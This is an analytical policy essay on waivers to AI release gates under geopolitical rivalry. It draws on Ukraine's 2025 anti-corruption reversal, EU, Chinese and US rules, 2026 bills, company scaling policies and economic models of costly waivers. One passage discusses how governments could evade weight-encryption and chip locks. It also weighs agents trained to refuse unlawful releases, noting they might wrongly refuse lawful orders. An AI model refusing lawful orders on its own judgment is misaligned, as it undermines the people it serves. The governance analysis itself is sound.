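Ukraine's government was fighting for survival when it tried to weaken two agencies that investigate and prosecute high-level corruption. On July 21, 2025, the security service searched the homes and offices of the agencies' staff. The next day, parliament voted to give the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, control over the agencies' cases, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law. He argued that the agencies needed to be cleared of Russian influence. They had recently brought charges against a close ally of his.

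Thousands of people protested that evening in Kyiv and other cities, although martial law restricts public gatherings. These were the first large protests against the government since the 2022 invasion. On July 24 Zelensky sent parliament a bill to restore the agencies' independence. Parliament passed it on July 31 by 331 votes to none, and many of those who voted for it had voted to curtail that independence nine days earlier. Article 157's wartime ban on constitutional amendments did not apply, because the agencies' independence rested on ordinary statutes.

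The European Union objected just as quickly. Its officials criticized the law on the day it passed, and European leaders spoke to Zelensky over the next two days. Ukraine needed independent anti-corruption agencies to join the EU and to receive much of its financial aid. On July 25 the European Commission announced that it would hold back about €1.5 billion of a payment because Ukraine had missed some reform targets. Those targets predated the July law, but the announcement reminded Kyiv that its aid depended on reform.

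The two pressures arrived together, so their effects can't be separated by date. The protests probably explain the speed, since foreign donors had complained about Ukrainian corruption for years and had usually waited months for results. But a government at war can outlast a few thousand demonstrators more easily than it can replace the money that pays its teachers and pensions. The two pressures also strengthened each other. The crowds made it hard for Zelensky to portray the agencies' independence as a foreign demand, and the EU's objections gave members of parliament a respectable reason to change their votes.

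The reversal hurt the country's leaders politically. In November 2025 the agencies exposed a kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company. Two ministers lost their jobs, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned.

Ukraine's case is the closest of these to existential rivalry, and publicity worked there even though the government cited the enemy to justify its actions. But few Ukrainians believed that controlling the anti-corruption agencies would help win the war, and losing European money could have contributed to defeat. A president who releases an AI model early will have a much stronger claim to be acting for the country's survival.

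### When publicity costs something

Publicity worked best where the people watching could respond quickly and did not depend on the leader. Investors can sell British bonds in minutes, and the EU could withhold money from Ukraine without Kyiv's consent. Members of Congress knew everything important about the Iran deadline, but they needed a two-thirds majority to act, and many belonged to the president's party.

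The penalty also has to threaten the leader's own goal. A British minister who overrules the bank to make borrowing cheaper risks making it more expensive, and Zelensky was endangering the war effort he wanted to protect. Criticism from legislators, by contrast, did not make the Iran war harder to fight. A president who releases an AI model early wants to get ahead of a rival, so a lost vote in Congress may matter less than allies who refuse to run the model or cloud companies that cannot legally host it.

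Waivers attract less public attention when they are repeated. A first use of the British override would be major news, while the yearly renewal of Carter's emergency goes almost unnoticed. Part of the difference is in the default. The British order lapses unless Parliament approves it, so the government needs a majority each time, whereas the president can continue an American emergency just by publishing a notice, unless Congress can stop it.

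AI waivers could quickly become routine. Developers release new frontier models every few months, and a rival that is close behind today will probably still be close behind at the next release. A president might need to issue four or five waivers a year, each justified by the same rival's progress. Reporters would cover the first one closely, but by the tenth, applying might be a formality.

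## How AI release gates have held up so far

Governments have rarely needed to waive an AI release gate, because few gates exist and most leave out the state's own use of AI.

### What the laws exempt

The European Union's AI Act creates a release gate for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Before being sold, each system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements that in most cases the provider does itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test for serious risks and reduce them, but they do not need approval before release. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market afterward.

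Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A company that sold the same system to banks and to an army would need an assessment only for the banks. In the 60-day scenario, a European leader could give an untested system to the armed forces on day 1 without violating the act.

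Article 46 provides a waiver for the systems that the act does cover. A national authority can allow a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the act's substantive requirements. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can require it to withdraw an unjustified permission. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system before they request permission. If the authority then refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

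Article 46 lets governments that do not answer to the leader who wants a waiver object to it, much as the EU could put pressure on Ukraine from outside. But it has hardly any track record. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, some of them until December 2027, partly to ease the burden on European companies. Legislators were thus discussing a delay to the gate before anyone had much reason to ask for a waiver.

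China's gate has been in force since August 2023. Under the country's interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The tests deal largely with political and social content. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent on test questions that a model should refuse. Companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

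Article 2 of the measures excludes organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, and a factory can run one, without registering. The exclusion also appears to cover an army that uses a model internally. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion and would have held companies responsible for the truthfulness of their training data. The final text dropped the draft's strictest demands, probably in part because officials did not want to hold back Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones.

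In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires U.S. civilian agencies to test AI before using it in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that the tests would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. As with the Clean Air Act exemptions, the official who makes the finding works for the organization that wants the waiver. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

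The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. It directs the department to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

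The limit on the board's power is encouraging for anyone drafting a release gate, because officials who wanted to remove obstacles as fast as possible still accepted that they could not set aside an act of Congress by memo. But Congress has not passed a testing law that would constrain the board.

American states have tried to write release gates into law, with little success. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal from the final law. Much of the opposition in both states came from fear of driving away AI companies, so a gate can fail for commercial reasons even when the state faces no foreign enemy.

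### How the United States got an informal gate

The Trump administration set out to deregulate AI rather than to control releases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes its aim as ensuring that the United States wins the AI race, particularly against China, by removing regulations the administration considered burdensome. The administration pursued that aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

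In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing program. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

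Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Export controls normally restrict what reaches foreigners, but if the developer of an online model cannot reliably tell which users are foreign, it may have to block everyone to comply.

The controls did not keep Fable off the market for long. By November, Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public. No public rule set out what a developer had to do to get such controls lifted, so another company whose model the government restricted would not know whether to add safeguards, run more tests or contact the White House.

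The next major model came from OpenAI, which announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, the company offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

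In late July the administration was close to finishing the framework for its voluntary program. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that basic questions remained open, including how the review would work, which models counted as frontier and whether the program was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was also unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

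On September 29 leading AI companies signed an accord with the president that also consists of voluntary commitments. The White House task force overseeing it later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Hiring an auditor does not delay or block a model's release, but it could make a later gate easier to run, because companies would already have given outside examiners access and some auditors would have experience with frontier models.

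### Whether the informal gate is a good one

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so it may have doubted that it could refuse. Without public rules, officials could clear one company and hold back a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also name one political party a "trusted partner" and give it a new model before an election, while leaving out the other.

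The administration's dispute with Anthropic gives grounds for this worry. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since February 2026 over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after the two disagreed about a contract for AI on classified systems. That dispute may have influenced the June controls, or the controls may have been a sincere response to dangerous models. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government published neither the standard it applied nor the evidence.

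Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, wrote both of the most detailed criticisms of the system, including the article on open questions. The center opposes the president on most issues, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

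The administration has a reasonable case too. A model that can break into computer systems is a national security problem as soon as outsiders can use it, and in June 2026 no statute provided for testing such a model before release. Export law was available and worked within a day. OpenAI's 12-day delay was a fifth of the hypothetical gate's 60 days, so the burden on the company was small. Publishing the framework might also show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry American officials and what the tests fail to catch. This last argument justifies keeping test questions secret, but it does not seem to require hiding which models the framework covers or how long a review may take.

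The legal basis for these gates is uneven. Ball and Frazier's objection that the administration could not make vetting mandatory applies to the testing program. The export controls rest on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't simply ask a judge to decide whether the government's reasons were good enough. Export controls therefore let the government restrict a model quickly but do little to make officials explain their decisions.

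These events count against the simple version of the skeptics' argument, in which rivalry pushes a government to release early. An administration determined to beat China held back two of the best American models. It had a good strategic reason, because a public release also gives the model to the rival's hackers. A government in a rivalry may want to use a model itself while keeping it from everybody else. In the 60-day scenario, the president could give the model to American agencies on day 1 and willingly let the public wait until day 60.

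The 2026 controls restricted the public and the companies, but not the government's own use of untested models. A gate that applies only to public release may therefore survive an existential rivalry, because the state gives up little by keeping it. Its survival, like compliance with an undemanding treaty, would be weak evidence that law restrains the state.

The informal gate also fails to bind the president in any of the three senses. It has no fixed test or waiting period for the president to break, and officials can clear a model in 12 days or in one. They also don't have to do it openly, and people can't recognize a waiver unless they know what the rule would otherwise have required. When the government cleared GPT-5.6, the public could not know whether the model had passed every test, passed only some, or gained approval because a competitor was about to launch.

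### Who could stop a model under the bills of late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had several proposals to put the government's power into law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act was the mildest of the four.

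| Bill | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The developer must still meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by ordering a halt | The developer can release |
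| Secure AI Act | The government | Nobody | The developer can release after giving access |

The last column matters most for waivers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model unless the government steps in, so a president who wants an early release needs no waiver as long as the Commerce Secretary doesn't intervene. Under the MONITOR Act, an official has to approve the model, which at least leaves a record of who approved it and when.

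Hashim and colleagues mention no waiver clause in their comparison of the three stronger bills, and Rep. Trahan's office lists none in its summary of the July version of FRONTIER. Even without a waiver, early release would still be possible, because all three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. A president in a hurry could press the department to approve a model, and outsiders would be unable to tell that approval from one based on the model's test results. A public waiver procedure might restrain the president more, because approval without full testing would be a separate decision that someone had to justify.

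The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which closes much of the gap Kwon and Casper identified. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. A president who feared a rival would probably want to suspend these limits first, because they slow the country's progress as well as its product launches.

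According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would combine civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." The emergency authority would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not have to meet most of the new requirements until December 2028, several generations of frontier models later. Until then, the government could halt models but would have few standards for deciding when to do so, as with the informal gate of 2026.

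None of the three stronger bills would override stricter state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked new state rules on catastrophic risk, and so would a September Senate draft that also gave the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The change matters for enforcement because a president can pressure the Commerce Secretary but not California's attorney general, so a gate in state law could keep applying to companies after the federal one had failed. It would probably not cover the federal government's own use of AI, because states have little power to regulate federal operations.

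Passage is uncertain. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three stronger bills, and on October 1 a Republican objection was enough to block an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### What the July FRONTIER text protects

The July version of FRONTIER would have set conditions for emergency orders against a model. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent for that. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer met them. Before going to court, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the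 Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would get a copy of every order.

These rules answer most of the complaints about the June controls on Anthropic, but they might not have prevented those controls. They would apply only to restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could give a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology away from China, and use export law again.

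The protections all favor the developer. A verification organization that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary wants the model released and does nothing, there is no order for a court to review or for Congress to receive. The one useful safeguard is that state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and referrals, so someone outside the president's control might learn of the warning. However, they could not issue the emergency order themselves.

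Rivalry could also influence the assessment before it reached the Secretary. Verifiers would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent and its cost at $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $20 billion. If the model's expected commercial benefits are $15 billion, the company has not done enough. If the verifier adds $10 billion for staying ahead of China, the benefits rise to $25 billion and the same model passes. The definition does not say whether a strategic advantage counts as a benefit. If it does, the test comes close to the calculation a president would make anyway, weighing the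 gain from early release against the risk of an accident. A government afraid of falling behind would then need no exception to the rule, because the test would already count the advantage of staying ahead.

Three definitions would help a government that wanted to use an untested model itself:

- "Catastrophic risk" leaves out lawful federal activity, so an agency's own lawful cyber operation could not justify an emergency order.
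- "Deploy" excludes giving a model to someone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could hand a model to an intelligence agency for "evaluation", and the two might disagree with Congress about when evaluating it had turned into using it.
- "Frontier developer" means an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A model that an agency trained for itself might fall outside the bill.

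The Commerce official in charge could also raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so that fewer models counted as frontier models. But that would require a public rulemaking, and the new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. That is too slow to be much use in a crisis, such as when a president learns that a rival will release its model in 30 days.

### Release gates that companies set for themselves

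AI companies wrote release gates for themselves before Congress considered most of these bills. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The policy already had a clause for something like existential rivalry. Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe, and if AI could help prevent that catastrophe. It would consult governments first and make its reasons public as far as possible.

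A 2024 revision broadened the exception from a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe to any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the reasoning that its model would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The policy influenced at least one release while it was in force. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and filters. Those safeguards cost the company money and annoyed some users but did not require it to give up the release. Anthropic never faced the harder test of having to withhold a valuable model for months under the policy while competitors carried on.

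In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, explaining that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers kept going. Under the new policy, it makes a narrower promise to consider delaying development if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company level with its competitors or slightly behind would have no such duty, although it would probably be most tempted to skip tests then.

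Anthropic changed its policy openly, before a particular model forced the decision, rather than using the exception in the old policy. This resembles Germany's defense exemption more than a secret breach, but Friedrich Merz needed votes from another party, while Anthropic's leadership and board could make the change they wanted on their own.

Two months after dropping the pledge, the company still limited Mythos at first to selected partners, who used it to find and repair security flaws. It may have held back because of its reputation, legal liability, the views of its staff or a sincere belief that the model was dangerous. Some restraint continued after the company had weakened its written rule, so such a rule may not be the cause of all the restraint shown while it is in force.

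OpenAI kept its release gate, but its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

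OpenAI's clause is better designed than several government waivers. It depends on a release that has already happened, whereas the president in the 60-day scenario acts on a secret report about a possible one. It also limits how far standards can fall in a single step. But nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the conditions are met. And if two companies had the same clause, each could cite the other's adjustment to justify its own, and both could end up with standards well below where they started without either breaking its policy.

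Legislation could make such policies more binding. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the July FRONTIER text would have done the same nationwide. Both let a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days after a significant change. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. If the law required the justification 30 days before the change, critics, customers and regulators would have a chance to object before the model was released.

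## Comparing impossible, slow and costly waivers for AI

A company that must justify weakening its safety policy 30 days in advance faces a small burden. Economists have studied how large such a burden should be, mainly for governments that want to overrule a central bank or suspend a trade agreement. Two of their models favor some burden, but one small enough that a government in serious trouble will accept it.

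### Overruling a central bank at a price

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government wants people to expect low inflation. But once they have agreed their wages, it can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. People know this, so they expect high inflation from the start. The government can solve this problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker will do too little when the economy suffers a severe shock. Lohmann therefore lets the government overrule the banker at a cost.

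In normal times, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker, so the banker sets policy freely. In an extreme crisis, the banker expects the government to step in, and so gives way just enough to prevent that.

A testing agency could take the banker's place. Suppose the agency wants 60 days of tests, the president wants 30, and the president's loss from waiting is the square of the number of extra days. Thirty extra days would be a loss of 900. If signing a waiver means a loss of 400, the president will accept up to 20 extra days, because 20² is 400. The agency therefore finishes in 50 days, and the president never signs a waiver.

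A waiver can thus change what the agency does even if nobody uses it. This may be another reason no British government has overruled the Bank of England. The effect is also a drawback, because the agency's concession leaves no public record. A drafter who relied on it would have to require the agency to publish how long it tested each model and what it left out.

According to Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Lohmann's arrangement works better than either a banker who shares the public's preferences or a stricter one whom nobody can overrule. But it requires the government to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely, which they find implausible. They also doubt that anyone can define the right trigger, because people will disagree about what counts as "extreme economic circumstances", the phrase in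 British law, and an opportunistic government can exploit the disagreement. A president could do the same with a clause about a rival that is "about to overtake" the country.

Mihov and Sibert prefer an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, new members resist inflation to build a reputation for toughness, but give it up when a shock is large enough. A testing board with staggered terms might likewise shorten the tests only in a grave crisis, and the president would need no power to intervene. But central bankers want a reputation for toughness because it lowers the inflation people expect, and testers would need their own reason to want one.

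### Escape clauses in trade agreements

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations on stated conditions and at a stated price. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. In every period, companies at home press their government for protection, and neither government knows in advance how strong the pressure will be. Let B be what a government would gain now by raising its barriers, k the price of using the escape clause, and K the highest price it would pay to stay in the agreement. It then follows three rules:

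- If B is below k, it keeps its barriers low.
- If B is at least k, and k is no higher than K, it raises its barriers, pays k and returns to the agreement in the next period.
- If B and k are both above K, it breaks the agreement for good.

Governments constantly use a clause that carries no penalty, so the agreement achieves little. If the penalty exceeds K, no government uses the clause, and the agreement looks strict until a severe shock destroys it. Rosendorff and Milner find that this collapse will eventually happen unless governments value the future enough to resist every shock. The best penalty is therefore between these extremes.

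K depends on how much a government cares about the future. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 a year to a government that gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before. All future years together are then worth 45, and the government will accept a loss of up to that much to stay in. If it gives each year only half the weight of the year before, all future years together are worth 5. A leader who doubts that the country will survive is closer to the second case. The largest loss such a leader will accept to preserve a rule is therefore smaller in the crises for which lawmakers want it to be large.

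In the model, a government pays voluntarily and in public to show the other side that it intends to keep the agreement in future. An international institution only has to report whether the government paid, and a testing agency could do the same for AI waivers.

The history of the GATT, the main trade agreement after the Second World War, fits the prediction that governments avoid an expensive exit. A country that used the agreement's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the cheaper rules against "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also bypassed the clause by pressing other countries to limit their exports "voluntarily".

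In the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, governments dealt with both problems. They banned the voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. Drafters of a release gate could likewise make evasion harder and the lawful exit easier.

Most of the arms control treaties that Rosendorff and Milner mention have no such clause, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer unexpected demands from voters and companies over arms than over trade. An AI gate resembles arms control in that it involves a rivalry between states, but it resembles trade in that it affects well-organized companies whose demands can change with each new model.

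### How high the price should be

An invented example shows how evasion limits the political penalty for signing a waiver. In a crisis, a leader gains between 0 and 100 from skipping the gate, with every value equally likely, and skipping harms other people by 60. Skipping is right only when the gain exceeds 60, which happens in 40 percent of crises. The leader ignores the harm to others and signs a waiver whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, which hurts only the leader.

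| Price of a waiver | Crises in which the leader waives | Average gain minus harm, over all crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −10 |
| 20 | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 60% | 6 |
| 60 | 40% | 8 |
| 80 | 20% | 6 |
| No waiver, and no evasion | 0% | 0 |

The best price for a waiver equals the harm that using it does to others. A waiver at that price is better than a ban that nobody can evade, and a free waiver is worse than either.

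Now suppose the leader can evade the gate at a cost of 40. Under a total ban, the leader will evade it whenever the gain exceeds 40, which is in 60 percent of crises. A waiver that costs 60 would do no better, because the leader would use a waiver only if it cost no more than evasion. A waiver that costs just under 40 would lead to about as many early releases as the ban, but they would be public. For the leader to use a waiver that costs 60, lawmakers would first have to make evasion cost at least 60.

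Rivalry changes the gains from waiving. If they range from 0 to 1,000, a leader who loses 60 by waiving will waive in 94 percent of crises. If the harm is still 60, all of those waivers are justified because the gain exceeds the harm. But if gains still range only from 0 to 100 and a frightened leader believes they are ten times as large, the leader will waive just as often, and more than half of the waivers will be mistakes.

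The leader may also suffer if the AI system fails, as in the race models where a disaster hurts everyone. A leader who expects a personal loss of 600 from skipping the tests, plus a penalty of 60 for the waiver, will sign only if the gain exceeds 660. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, this happens in 34 percent of crises. Removing the penalty would raise the share only to 40 percent, whereas keeping it and halving the expected personal loss to 300 would raise the share to 64 percent. A president's beliefs about the danger can therefore matter much more than the penalty, which is a good reason to require the president to read the early test results before signing.

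### Making a waiver impossible

A law without waivers gives companies no waiver to lobby for and the president no reason to invent an emergency. It is also the easiest design for a rival to understand. Its weakness is that a president desperate to release a model must either obey the law or evade it, and the torture memos show how lawyers can help evade a ban by reading its definitions narrowly.

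Encrypting a model's weights and dividing the key among several holders could make the ban harder to evade, because no holder could unlock the weights alone. For example, the developer, the testing agency, a court and two independent bodies could each hold a share, with any three shares enough to unlock the model. A president who controlled the agency and persuaded the developer would still need a third share.

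But the government could use orders or threats to get the shares from holders within its territory. An ally could hold a share abroad, but few states would give a foreign government a say in their own defense. The developer also needs usable weights to train and test the model, so a copy may already exist outside the lock.

Hardware locks would work at a later stage. They could stop chips from running a large model unless it carried a digital certificate from the testing agency. But whoever issues certificates could approve an untested model, and the government could make the chip manufacturer change the software that checks the certificates. Older chips would have no lock, and an intelligence agency with its own engineers and time to prepare could probably get around the lock on newer ones.

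A newer possibility is to train AI agents to refuse to help with an unlawful release. This would matter more as agents take over work that now requires many people, because an official who once needed a hundred engineers, any of whom might object, may soon need only obedient agents. Agents that checked for a certificate before publishing a model or connecting it to a military network could restore some of the resistance that human officials provide.

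Whoever controls the agents' training could remove the refusal, and a forged certificate might deceive the agents. They might refuse lawful orders by mistake, which would be dangerous during an attack. Since the developer writes the agents' rules, this design gives a private company some power over the elected government. A law could require outside inspectors to test the agents and record every change to them.

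All three technical barriers can delay a president and increase the number of people who must take part in a breach. None makes a waiver impossible for a state that controls the companies, the chips and the people who hold the keys. If the barriers worked perfectly, the government could not use an untested model even when it was the only defense against an attack.

### Making a waiver slow

Delay gives testers time to find problems and others time to object. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) contains the best-developed proposal for combining delay with votes. It would let the executive use emergency powers without legislative approval for a week, or for at most two weeks if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the powers for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent and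 every later one 80 percent.

The rising thresholds give smaller and smaller minorities the power to end the emergency. Ackerman also expects them to help cautious legislators, who can vote for the first extension to show that they take the threat seriously and oppose a later one. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency, but each extension requires 60 percent and lasts at most three months.

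For AI releases, the thresholds would have to apply to successive waivers. Legislators can end an emergency power because it continues from month to month, but they cannot recall published weights by voting two months after a release. Congress might allow a simple majority to approve the first waiver in a year and require 60 percent for the second, 70 percent for the third and 80 percent for the fourth. A president who cited the same rival for each new model would then find each waiver harder to get than the last, whereas national emergencies in the US became routine. A US statute could not make the thresholds permanent, because a later Congress could repeal them by an ordinary vote.

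Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorism, which can kill many people without replacing the government. He concedes that any limit on emergency powers may take away tools that a country fighting for its survival needs. An existential rivalry is closer to a fight for survival, at least in the minds of the leaders involved.

How much a delay sets a state back depends on how fast AI improves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the tasks models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are software work. At that pace, task length grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days and about 1.5 in 60 days.

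Suppose two countries develop equally capable models at the same time, but one always releases its models 90 days later. When that country's users have a model that can handle 10-hour tasks, the rival's users will have one that can handle 18-hour tasks. The ratio stays the same as long as the gate delays only release. It could grow if the gate also stopped developers from using a new model to build the next one.

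A factor of 1.8 in task length doesn't mean 1.8 times as much military power. A model that works for 18 hours might find a flaw in a rival's defenses that a 10-hour model would miss, or both might find it. Still, these numbers make a long wait hard to defend if the countries are level. A 10-day wait reduces task length by a factor of only about 1.07, so the most useful delay is a short one that covers the most important tests.

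### Making a waiver costly and public

The law professor Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who face a grave threat may break the law if they openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve what they did or hold them responsible. Officials have a reason to hesitate because they cannot be sure of approval.

Under Gross's proposal, a release gate would need no waiver clause. The president would break the law, say so and ask Congress for approval. Lawyers would have less reason to stretch the statute, and an early release would remain a breach instead of becoming a normal procedure. Ackerman fears that public lawbreaking could escalate once officials treat it as a virtue, especially if they can keep the public frightened.

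Approval after the fact can also come late. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus without Congress in April 1861, early in the Civil War, and Congress did not authorize suspension until March 1863. Such approval also tends to reward luck. If one reckless release in ten causes a disaster, nine out of ten presidents who make one can tell Congress that nothing went wrong.

A formal waiver can make the decision public before the release. The law could require the president to sign it personally, publish the reasons and name the officials who recommended it. Naming them matters because a president may leave office before anything goes wrong, while a senior official may want another job. The official who led the tests should also sign a statement of the results so far. The statement would not block the release, but it would prevent the president from later claiming ignorance of those results.

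A waiver that needs only the president's signature may be too easy to issue, as the renewals of old national emergencies suggest. An expiry date makes a waiver harder to keep, because the president must win support again. The law could also make the government pay for any damage the untested model causes, which would tie the amount to the harm without lawmakers having to guess the right figure in advance. But the money would come from taxpayers, and victims might be unable to prove which model had hurt them.

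Judges will probably defer to the president's assessment of a rival's progress, so court review is most useful when the law's requirements depend on facts that judges can verify, such as whether the required tests took place and whether the waiver has expired.

### Secrets and releases that nobody can reverse

The evidence for an AI waiver will often be secret. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a similar problem in trade, where each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. If outsiders cannot check a claim of urgent need, putting a price on the waiver can discourage some exaggeration, because a government that exaggerates still has to pay. But a price does not help outsiders detect when a leader sincerely believes a bad intelligence report.

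Someone outside the executive therefore needs to see the report. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three of its members for chair, and the governing party would choose one. The committee could decide how much to tell other legislators and the public. Its members might still be unable to judge a technical report, and a frightening briefing could win them over. They would therefore need advisers who understand both the intelligence and the models.

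Sexton would bring intelligence agencies into the safety evaluation itself, because classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release. That would be easier if a government agency ran the tests than if private auditors did. It would also give the executive more influence over the result.

One part of the secret evidence becomes easier to check with time. If the president says a rival will release a model in 30 days, the committee can later check whether it did. The law could require the president to file the predicted date under seal and the committee to publish it afterward. A president who had cited three releases that never happened would find a fourth waiver harder to justify. The committee could not check predictions this way if the rival kept its model secret.

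Secret use by the home government is a harder problem, because no waiver clause helps if officials never ask for a waiver. The gate has to cover internal use by the developer and use by government agencies, and inspectors need computer logs of who ran the model and when. Employees need a lawful way to report a breach to someone with the necessary clearance. Even then, a few people working on a separate copy might go unnoticed for a long time.

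The Center for American Progress raises the related danger that officials could secretly make a model's release conditional on control over what it tells users. A law that requires officials to publish waivers should therefore also require them to publish any conditions attached. Otherwise a developer might accept political instructions in return for an early launch.

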